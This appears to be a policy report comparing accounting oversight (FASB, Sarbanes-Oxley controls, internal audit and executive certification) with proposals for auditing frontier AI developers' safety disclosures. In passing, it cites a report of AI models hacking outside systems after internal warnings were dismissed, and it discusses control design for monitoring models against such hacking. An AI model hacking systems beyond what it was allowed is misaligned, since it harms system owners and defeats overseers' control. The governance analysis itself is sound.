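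The banks may have been partly right about panic prices, but two weeks was too short to find out. FASB already had the compulsory fee by 2009, so it did not need the banks' money. It gave way because Congress could take over its job. Independent funding is still worth having for an AI standard-setter, but it protects against pressure from the companies that pay and does little against pressure from legislators.

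An AI standard-setter would also have fewer allies than FASB. Its standards apply to thousands of companies with different interests, and large investors lobby for honest figures. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, and the people who read safety reports are much less organised than investors.

### Seven candidates for AI

No body yet does for AI safety disclosures what FASB does for accounts. Seven existing or proposed arrangements could do part of the job.

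| | Who decides | Who pays | How fast it can revise | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Agency staff, after public comment | Congress | No fixed schedule; update of the 2023 framework under way | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts draft, EU authorities approve | Mainly the European Commission | First version took about ten months; review at least every two years | Signatories, though the AI Act binds other providers too |
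| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, by vote | Members' fees, sales of standards, experts' employers | About three years for a new standard; review every five | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Industry bodies | Member companies | Member companies | As fast as members agree | Nobody |
| California, under SB 813 | A state agency, advised by working groups | The state | First criteria by January 1, 2028, then regular review | Auditors that want the state's designation |
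| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Mainly the federal budget | First rules within 180 days, then yearly review | Large developers, if the bill passes |
| Audit standards board | Auditors, with industry and regulators | Not specified | Continuously | Nobody, unless a regulator adopts its standards |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognised one, which overlooks the international standards. The framework is voluntary guidance for managing AI risk and does not prescribe what a developer must report about a dangerous capability. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the department formed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The center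 works with developers on voluntary testing, so it has some of the expertise a standard-setter would need, but it cannot require disclosure.

The two main international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An outside firm can certify that a company meets them, but the standard has no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so a reader can learn little about any particular model from the certificate.

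The EU Code is the closest to a working disclosure standard, because it specifies what developers must report and when. The AI Act treats it as a stopgap until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. The Code's main weakness for comparing developers' results is that the full reports go to the regulator, so outsiders cannot see them.

Industry bodies have the expertise and can move fastest. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes technical reports, and private companies sell standards such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) welcomes the forum's work but warns that it could leave developers in control of their own standards. The paper points out that nobody would accept this from a company having its accounts audited.

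California nearly created a public standard-setter. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for developers that went well beyond it. Amendments on August 24, 2026 removed the commission and the standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed those changes the next day but still opposed the bill. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6, and it became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

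The final version, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to advise on the "identification of standards", a much weaker task than writing them. Each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. The amendments also narrowed the definition of an audit, which in an earlier draft covered whether a system met the minimum safety requirements in state law and in the enacted text covers the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with that law.

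The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an "identified" standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill does not specify who identifies a standard or how. This criticism is fair, and section 108 shows how a law can avoid the problem by naming the agency that recognises accounting standards and setting conditions for the body that writes them.

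Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set binding minimum requirements for developers' frameworks after public notice and comment. A developer that broke the bill's framework duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The six-month deadline for the first rules looks optimistic, since federal agencies often need more than a year, and developers could challenge the rules in court.

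The bill would require compliance audits to follow "generally accepted" approaches and methods, but it names nobody to decide which ones qualify. In accounting that phrase has meaning because the SEC recognises FASB, whereas in AI each auditor could argue that its own methods qualify. The bill may never pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

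Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board modelled partly on FASB. People who build audit methods and carry out audits would run it, with help from regulators and industry. Working groups would cover particular uses such as medicine. Like FASB, the board would issue guidance as new cases came up, and regulators would decide what to make compulsory. But much of its work would resemble the PCAOB's, because it would tell auditors how to audit, and someone would still have to tell developers what to disclose.

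The proposal favors broad principles, such as openness about training, backed by some minimum rules. Principles stay useful longer as models change, but two auditors may apply the same principle differently, which the PCAOB's measurability test is meant to prevent. Frequent guidance on particular cases would reduce such differences. The proposal does not say who would pay for the board, and Manheim and colleagues concede that the board would not by itself prevent industry capture.

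### Setting standards early or waiting for better science

Suppose two developers give the same virology questions to equally capable models, each with a 40% chance of answering any question correctly on one attempt. The first developer allows one attempt and reports a score of about 40%. The second allows five, counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. An early standard would make the two reports comparable and let readers track each developer's results from one model to the next.

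A standard can also be set too early. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several models and gained image features in less than a year. Developers assumed that models producing only text could not carry out long projects, until a program called AutoGPT linked many model calls together in early 2023. Questions from fixed tests can also leak into training data, and developers have a reason to get as close as possible to any numerical limit. The Business Software Alliance worries that California will favor particular methods before the field has matured. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

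Most of these objections concern which tests to use and where to set the limits. They apply much less to a rule about describing tests. A standard could already require developers to list every test of a dangerous capability and the conditions that affect the score, such as the number of attempts. If researchers later abandoned the virology test, the rule would still apply to its replacement. Even these rules will need revision, though. The number of attempts is informative for a model answering questions, but not for a team of agents working for three days. The computing budget would be a better measure for the team.

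Share options followed roughly this path. The 1995 standard made companies disclose the cost of options in a footnote even if they left it out of profit, so by 2004 investors had years of figures. But the compromise had no end date, and the question was reopened only after the Enron scandal. An AI standard that begins with disclosure alone should set a date by which the standard-setters must decide whether the science can support common tests and limits.

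## Building and testing internal controls over safety claims

Developers required to list every test of a dangerous capability can do so only if they know which tests they ran. At a large developer, several teams may test dozens of versions of one model, and whoever writes the transparency report relies on what those teams pass on. Public companies have the same difficulty when they report sales. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley addresses it by requiring them to examine the procedures behind their figures as well as the figures themselves.

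### What section 404 requires

Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's controls every year and publish the assessment, and section 404(b) requires the auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from 404(b), and in 2020 the SEC exempted many more with under $100 million in revenue. Both groups must still assess their own controls.

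An auditor can confirm the software company's $300,000 figure by redoing the sum. To judge the controls, the auditor asks whether the company would have noticed if the figure had been wrong. If the auditor finds a large error and the company corrects it before publication, the accounts can get a clean opinion while the controls get an adverse one.

The assessment describes the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year. A company whose controls failed in June can fix them in the autumn and report them as effective in December. That is tolerable for accounts, since the company can still correct June's errors before it publishes the year's figures. It would work badly for safety claims, because a developer that released an untested model in June cannot undo the release. A controls report on an AI developer should therefore cover the whole year.

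Management also needs a benchmark for "effective". Nearly all US companies use the framework from COSO, a committee that five accounting and finance associations sponsor. COSO published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It has five components:

- Control environment: senior people care about accuracy, hire competent staff and hold them to account.
- Risk assessment: the company works out how its reports could go wrong, for example through a salesperson's side letter.
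- Control activities: staff carry out specific checks, such as comparing invoices with contracts.
- Information and communication: the accountants hear about it when the sales team changes a contract.
- Monitoring: someone checks that the other four still work.

The 2013 version also covers non-financial reporting, so a developer could apply it to safety disclosures more or less as it stands.

The control environment is probably the hardest component to audit, and a bad one can make the others ineffective. At WorldCom, senior finance staff ordered the false accounting entries. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, better checklists would have helped little, because the warnings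 had already reached people who could act on them.

### Design, operation and the ranking of failures

The software company's accountant checks the subscription liability every month. If the check doesn't include asking the sales team about side letters, the control has a gap in its design, and even an accountant who follows it perfectly would miss a customer's right to cancel. If the check is well designed but nobody does it in November because the accountant is on leave, the control has failed in operation.

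Auditors test a control's design by following one transaction from start to finish and asking at each step what could go wrong. They test whether the control works in practice by examining records from a sample of months or by repeating the check themselves. Interviews alone are weak evidence because people tend to describe the procedure they are supposed to follow.

Auditors and managers then rank what they find:

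- A control deficiency is any flaw in design or operation that could let an error through.
- A significant deficiency is serious enough for the directors who oversee reporting to hear about it.
- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught.

Management cannot call its controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Deficiencies are ranked by the error they could have allowed, so a company can have a material weakness in a year when every figure is correct. For the company with a $2 million profit and a $100,000 threshold, one missed monthly check might be a minor deficiency, but a failure to review any of its contracts would be a material weakness. A second control can lower the ranking, for instance if the finance director compares all revenue with the contracts every quarter and would catch the error that way.

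### What section 404 has cost and achieved

Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply with Section 404 from late 2004, while smaller ones got a delay of about three years. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below the threshold should be much alike, so a sharp difference between them probably comes from the rule. Some companies may have kept their share value down to avoid the rule, so Iliev used their 2002 values, from before they had much reason to do so.

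Compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the size threshold. It also led them to report profits more cautiously, as Congress intended, but on balance it reduced their market value. These results are good evidence about small companies in the rule's first years, but weak evidence about large ones, for which the same work is a much smaller share of revenue.

The early costs were also unusually high. The PCAOB's first standard led auditors to test many minor controls, and in 2007 the board replaced it with one that starts from the largest risks. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that complying with section 404 cost companies an average of about $2.9 million a year before the change and $2.3 million after it. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office reported that when companies lost their exemption from 404(b), their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in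 the first year.

The benefits are harder to measure. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in future earnings because they left control problems unrepaired. The earnings figure is much less certain than the fee figure because it depends on an estimate of which companies had unreported problems. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that small companies disclosed more material weaknesses once management had to report on controls, even without a separate opinion from the auditor. Self-assessment may therefore deliver a good part of the benefit cheaply for small companies.

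Both management and auditors miss many control weaknesses. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the errors were happening. A company that admits a material weakness almost certainly has one, but a clean report is much weaker evidence that the controls work.

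Cost is a poor argument against similar reports from frontier developers. Even a cost of $2.3 million is less than 0.5% of the $500 million revenue threshold at which the state laws treat a developer as large. The time of the few people who understand the tests is scarcer than money, and an auditor who repeated the PCAOB's early mistake would waste a lot of that time.

### The White House accord

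On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU Code, did not sign the accord. The six companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and in early December they agreed on dates for parts of each. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from a White House statement.

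| Layer in the accord | Counterpart at a public company | Agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls over models | Controls over financial reporting, which management assesses under 404(a) | Roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit department | Team in place by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Auditor's opinion on controls under 404(b) | Auditor hired by December 31 |
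| Independent committee of the board | Audit committee | Meeting to review compliance by January 31 |

The layers match well in form, but section 404 covers controls over what a company reports, while the accord covers controls over the models, such as monitoring for biological and chemical threats and preventing models from hacking into systems. A company that loses money every year can still have excellent controls under section 404 if it reports the losses correctly. None of the accord's four layers calls for a published report, so a developer could have excellent controls over its models and tell the public nothing.

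According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the internal team and the external auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". This mainly tests whether the controls are carried out as planned, rather than whether they are well designed. If a developer intends to search its logs for hacking once a month and does so, the control is operating as intended, even though a model could do a great deal of damage between searches. To judge the design as well, an auditor would need permission and a benchmark such as COSO.

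In September the companies promised an internal team to check whether their monitoring worked. The looser December wording promises a team to monitor model safety, which is the job of the controls themselves. A company that followed the December wording literally could have two teams monitoring its models and nobody checking whether the monitoring works.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have little to test at first. Public companies had more than two years between the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley and the first reports under section 404, and many still struggled.

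The commitments are voluntary. The companies "will aim" to meet them, and the accord sets no clear penalty for missing one, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the accord sets no date for finishing an audit or having the safeguards fully in place, and does not define the "critical areas" the controls must cover. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity among the tasks for December. The government task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, which *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises.

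The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until that happens, the most useful test of the accord will be whether any company admits that a control failed.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the managers whose work they check cannot easily silence them. New York Stock Exchange rules require listed companies to have an internal audit function, though Sarbanes-Oxley itself does not. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss what such a team at an AI developer should examine, who should staff it, how often it should audit and what information it should have access to. Their ratings of the options are judgements based on professional standards and other industries, not measured results.

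The team could examine the model itself, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model examines the source of danger most directly, but it needs scarce experts, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, can reuse established cybersecurity methods. Audits of decision-making cost the least and can be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies but left a known software flaw unpatched, and hackers used the flaw to steal its data.

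The paper favors a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can look at the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, and the outsiders add expertise and credibility. Staff who move over from a safety team should not audit controls they recently helped design. The accord creates a similar risk because it makes the internal team responsible for both checking the controls and ensuring that problems get fixed. Internal auditors usually recommend a repair, leave managers to make it, and then test it, so that they don't end up auditing their own work.

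Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases come about every 110 days, so by the next audit a finding could be three models old. Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from safety work. The paper suggests yearly audits for slow-changing areas such as board oversight, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, six-to-eight-week reviews after a shock, and automated checks where systems produce suitable records. These audits are large, and the paper's sample plan allows 100 days for one that covers only cyber-capability evaluations.

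The auditors' conclusions depend on the evidence they can access. Policies and procedures show how a developer designed a control, but the auditors need interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether it works. The paper suggests giving auditors time-limited access to sensitive files, or letting them examine the files in a secure room where they can't make copies. If a developer still withholds the technical evidence, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain why.

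### Controls for one safety claim

A developer that wants to state that "every model was tested for dangerous capabilities before release" first has to define its terms. "Every model" could mean each new or substantially changed model, "tested" that staff finished and recorded every evaluation the developer's framework requires, and "release" the moment anyone outside the company can use the model. This definition of "release" leaves out models that only employees use, and the developer should say so.

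The table gives one control for each of six ways the claim could be false. Some of the tests, such as checking that the evaluated and deployed models are identical, follow suggestions by Gomez and colleagues.

| Risk | Control | Owner | Evidence | Test | Material weakness if... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is missing from the list | Servers run only models in a central register | Head of infrastructure | Register, server logs | Trace every model in the logs to the register | Staff can serve an unregistered model to customers unnoticed |
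| Release comes before testing ends | Release system requires a signed test record | Release manager | Times of sign-off and release | Try to release a dummy model without a record | One engineer can bypass the block and leave no trace |
| The tested version differs from the released one | System compares digital fingerprints of the weights | Head of security | Both fingerprints | Recalculate them | A changed model can keep its old test record |
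| The team skips a required test | A second reviewer compares results with the framework | Head of evaluations | Signed checklist, raw results | Repeat the comparison | Nobody outside the testing team does the comparison |
| Someone deletes a bad result | Testers cannot edit the results log | Head of data systems | Log, access permissions | Try to delete an entry from a tester's account | Testers can delete results and no backup exists |
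| A major change passes as a minor update | Staff outside the product team classify updates | Compliance officer | Written reasons for each decision | Reclassify a sample independently | The product team classifies its own updates without review |

The trial release and the trial deletion matter because there is little evidence that a control works if nobody has challenged it. If the log shows no blocked releases all year, that could mean either that everyone followed the rules or that the block does not work.

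Suppose the developer released 40 models and updates that needed testing. The release system handled 38 normally. Engineers used an emergency override for the other two, which fixed urgent security flaws, and both passed their tests a week later. The claim is false, because both were released before they were tested. If the override left a record and the compliance officer found it before publication, the report can give the true figure of 38 out of 40. In that case, the controls over the disclosure worked, although the control over release did not. If the override leaves no record, the developer has a material weakness even in a year when nobody uses the override.

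All six controls could also work perfectly while the tests are poor measures of danger, as a multiple-choice virology test would be. Strict controls may make this slightly worse, because when an unfinished test can delay a release, the people who want to release have a reason to keep the list of tests short and easy.

The developer could add a control over the choice of tests, such as a yearly review by outside biologists who put their objections in writing. An auditor can check that the review took place, that the biologists saw the real tests and that the developer answered their objections, though those checks would not show whether the biologists were right about what makes a model dangerous. The auditor could still report which tests the developer dropped during the year, and when.

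## Making executives certify the disclosure

Even if a developer's controls produce an accurate list of dropped tests, its managers can leave the list out of the report. At a public company, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify decisions about what to report. Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to sign two certifications with each annual and quarterly report, one under section 302 and one under section 906.

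### What the two officers sign

In the section 302 certificate, whose contents are in the U.S. Code (2010), each officer states that:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. To the officer's knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make its statements misleading.
3. To the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.
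4. The signing officers are responsible for the controls, designed them so that material information reaches the officers, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and gave their conclusions in it.
5. They have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.
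6. They have disclosed any significant change in the controls since the evaluation.

The second and third statements cover only what the officer knows. The others have no such limit because they mostly concern the officer's own actions. An officer who never evaluated the controls has signed a false certificate even if every figure in the report is right.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, prescribes the certificate's exact wording, which officers may not change even trivially. The SEC also interpreted "fairly presents" as a broader test than following accounting standards. Suppose the $1.2 million subscription is a quarter of the software company's sales, and the customer has told the chief executive that it won't renew. The $300,000 is still correct, but a report that describes steady growth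 and leaves out the customer's decision could mislead investors. This broader test is useful for AI safety disclosures, which have no equivalent of accounting standards.

The same rule introduced "disclosure controls". These cover everything a company must report, including non-financial information, whereas section 404 covers only controls over the accounts. Certificates now mention both kinds of control, as in Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Exhibit 31.02*. The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of reading and thinking to the work on a foreign company's annual report.

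Section 906, a criminal provision, requires officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, but signing carelessly is not a crime. If the officer also signs "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. In criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was illegal. Few executives could knowingly sign a false report without also knowing that it was illegal, so the two offences are hard to distinguish.

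Congress drafted the section in a hurry, and it has at least two oddities. The words "fully complies" have no materiality limit, so a trivial filing error could in theory be a crime, though the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) doubted that courts would accept this. The section also sets penalties for signing falsely but none for refusing to sign. *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (Biden, 2003) put on record a Justice Department letter confirming that prosecutors could use existing criminal law against officers who fail to file. An AI law could avoid both problems by defining a material error and setting a penalty for not signing.

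### Certificates from lower managers

The chief executive of a large company can't check every contract, so most companies collect sub-certifications, which are signed statements from the managers who supply the information. At the software company, the controller might send a questionnaire after the quarter ends. The head of sales confirms that there are no side letters, and the head of billing confirms that staff did the monthly check. The controller follows up on missing answers and reports any problems to the officers before they sign.

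EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies, of which 92% use such certificates every quarter. Half have between 11 and 30 people sign, and a quarter have more than 50. About two-thirds send everyone the same questions. Many respondents said the process had rarely or never raised a concern. That could mean other controls catch problems first, or that managers sign without much thought.

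Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) points out that Section 302 does not apply to these lower managers. Their signatures help the chief executive show a reasonable basis for signing, but they can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible. If a manager who has committed fraud signs a clean certificate, a subordinate who knows about the fraud may feel less obliged to report it.

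An AI developer would need to ask different people different questions. The head of evaluations could certify that the list of tests is complete, the head of security that the tested and released weights match, and the release manager that the report includes every emergency override. In the earlier example of 40 releases, the release manager should list the two models released before testing in their certificate.

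### What certification has achieved

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth overstated its revenue by more than $2.6 billion between 1996 and 2002, according to JURIST's *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007). Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, but the jury acquitted him in June 2005, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*.

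Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the defence lawyer Charna Sherman called it a blow to the act, while the Columbia law professor John Coffee noted that false certification was only one of the 36 counts. Coffee's point seems stronger, because jurors who doubted that Scrushy knew about the fraud could hardly find that he had knowingly signed a false certificate.

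But this also shows why section 906 adds so little to a prosecution. Prosecutors have to prove much the same knowledge as they would for fraud, which already carries a long sentence. They rarely use section 906, and when they do, it is usually alongside fraud charges. It has contributed to some convictions. Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges. The government did better in its civil case against Scrushy, which had a lower standard of proof, and he settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007.

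The SEC can enforce section 302 without proving intent, but it seldom does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by Marc and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen cases against chief executives and chief financial officers under the certification rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely because an officer was negligent in certifying, and most of its targets in certification cases ran small companies. The Steinbergs conclude that the requirement has failed to do what Congress wanted. Their figures show that officers have little to fear from the SEC for certifying carelessly, but don't measure how many officers asked harder questions before signing.

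Researchers have also studied whether investors reacted to certification. In June 2002, a month before Congress passed the act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to recent accounts or explain under oath why they could not. Of the 688 companies with an August 14 deadline, more than 95% certified in time. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem) found no significant share-price reaction for companies that certified or for those that didn't. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". The market had not sorted them perfectly, because HealthSouth was among the companies that certified.

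*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) found a different result for 40 banking companies, whose shares gained about 0.85% to 1% more than expected in connection with certification. The daily gains were significant only for banks that signed at least five days early. Gains were larger at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to judge. This pattern is plausible, because investors should learn more from a signature when they know less to begin with, but the sample is small and all 40 banks signed within the same two weeks.

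If that is right, certification could be more informative about AI developers than about most companies, because outsiders can see so little of the developers' testing. But the main reason to require certification is to make executives more careful, and neither study measured whether signing had that effect.

### False statements under the AI laws

The AI laws already ban some false statements about safety, and the main federal bill would too. California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The New York and Illinois laws appear to include the same rule and its exception. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists false statements among the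 violations the Illinois attorney general can punish. The penalties for New York and Illinois below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The developer, with penalties only for large ones | The developer | The developer |
| What it covers | Material falsehoods about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Apparently the same | Any inaccuracy or false impression on a required topic in a transparency report |
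| Knowledge required | None | Apparently none | The developer must know |
| Exception | Statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Apparently the same | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

Suppose an evaluations team mistakenly copies a virology score of 62% into a transparency report and nobody checks it. The correct figure is 72%, which is above the developer's danger threshold. California could penalise the developer if a reasonable company would have caught the error. This part of the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would not apply, because nobody knew the figure was wrong.

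The bill is stricter in one way because it has no materiality limit, so even a small deliberate inaccuracy would count. Its good-faith exception is hard to interpret, because a company that knowingly makes an inaccurate statement has usually not acted in good faith. The exception might protect a developer that deliberately simplified a dangerous result. For very large developers, the bill separately penalises material misrepresentations and omissions in the reports they file after an IVO's assessment, whether or not the developer knew of them.

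None of these laws, nor the bill, requires an officer of the developer to sign the transparency report, not even the chief executive who decided to release the model. Illinois instead requires the lead outside auditor to sign the audit report, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The bill would also have the IVO's lead partner certify that its assessment is accurate and omits nothing material.

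Executives already face some personal risk, because wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime, with a maximum of five years in prison in most cases. If the FRONTIER Act passed, that law could apply to false statements in the incident reports and risk summaries that developers would have to send to the Commerce Department. But prosecutors would first have to work out who was responsible for the statement, which is much easier when someone has signed it.

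*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes to close this gap with personal certification, along with independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies today are in much the same position as public companies before 2002. It also covers harms other than catastrophic risk, such as suicides linked to chatbots. It would make companies disclose features that make a system seem human, and would ban them from avoiding blame by treating an AI system as a legal person. Certification supports that ban by naming a responsible person. The comparison with 2002 is a good argument for outside checks but a weaker one for certification, because there is little evidence of what certification achieved.

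### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Securities law applies much more broadly to public companies, and it can cover what they tell investors about safety.

To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement. This has no section 302 certificate, but the chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors sign it. If it contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company and the signers without proving intent. The signers can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation.

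Executives sign the section 302 and 906 certificates starting with the company's first quarterly or annual report. The SEC expects disclosure controls to pick up developments and risks in the company's business, so an AI developer would need a way to get a bad test result to the people who write its filings. Suppose a new model fails a safety test and the company has to delay a release it expected to bring in a fifth of next year's revenue. If the news never leaves the evaluations team, the disclosure controls have failed, even if the accounts are accurate.

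Securities law also covers statements outside the filings. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, can apply to a transparency report or blog post that misleads investors about something material, if the company acted deliberately or recklessly. The rule covers private companies' shares too, but a listed company has far more shareholders who can sue. By contrast, only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois AI law.

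The SEC's case against Boeing shows how this can work for safety claims. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control software. A second plane crashed the following March. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the SEC's charges of misleading investors, without admitting them. The SEC based the case on negligence, using another anti-fraud provision that covers the sale of securities.

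Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. A shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, so a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands of strangers may matter less to the share price than a delayed product. Companies must disclose what the rules require and avoid half-truths, but they can otherwise often stay silent, even about material facts. Courts tend to treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer such wording.

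### A model certificate for a safety report

A certificate for AI could keep the structure of section 302 but would need a different second signer, because a finance chief knows little about virology tests. The head of safety is the obvious choice. Each would sign the following statement with every transparency report:

1. I have read this report on [model and version].
2. To my knowledge, it contains no false statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make it misleading. A fact is material if it could change a decision under our framework about release, safeguards or telling a regulator.
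3. The report lists every evaluation of a dangerous capability that we ran, or had others run, on this model and its earlier test versions. It also lists every planned evaluation that we dropped, and why.
4. The report lists every departure from our framework that I know of or that our controls found.
5. Where the report gives a judgement of risk, I hold that judgement. The report explains its basis, describes the main evidence against it, and includes any written dissent from the staff who ran the tests.
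6. The redactions do not make the public version misleading, and our auditor has the full text.
7. I am responsible for the controls behind this report. I evaluated them within the past 90 days, and the report gives my conclusions.
8. I have told our auditor and the board about every material weakness, and about any attempt, however minor, to falsify, delete or hide a test result.

The law should set the certificate's wording, as the SEC did, and let an officer who can't sign explain why to the regulator, as the SEC's order of June 2002 allowed. A careless mistake should bring at most a civil penalty. Criminal penalties should apply only to officers who know the certificate is false, so that an executive can't face prison because an engineer forgot to record a test.

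Critics will likely object that executives will disclose less if they have to sign, and this is largely right about anything the law leaves optional. A lawyer reviewing a 200-page report will want to cut every sentence the law doesn't require, and may start with a candid page on what the developer does not understand about its model. The third and fourth statements limit the damage, because leaving out a test or a known breach of the framework would make the certification false. The law could also let developers publish optional material in an uncertified annex, which the ordinary ban on misleading statements would still cover.

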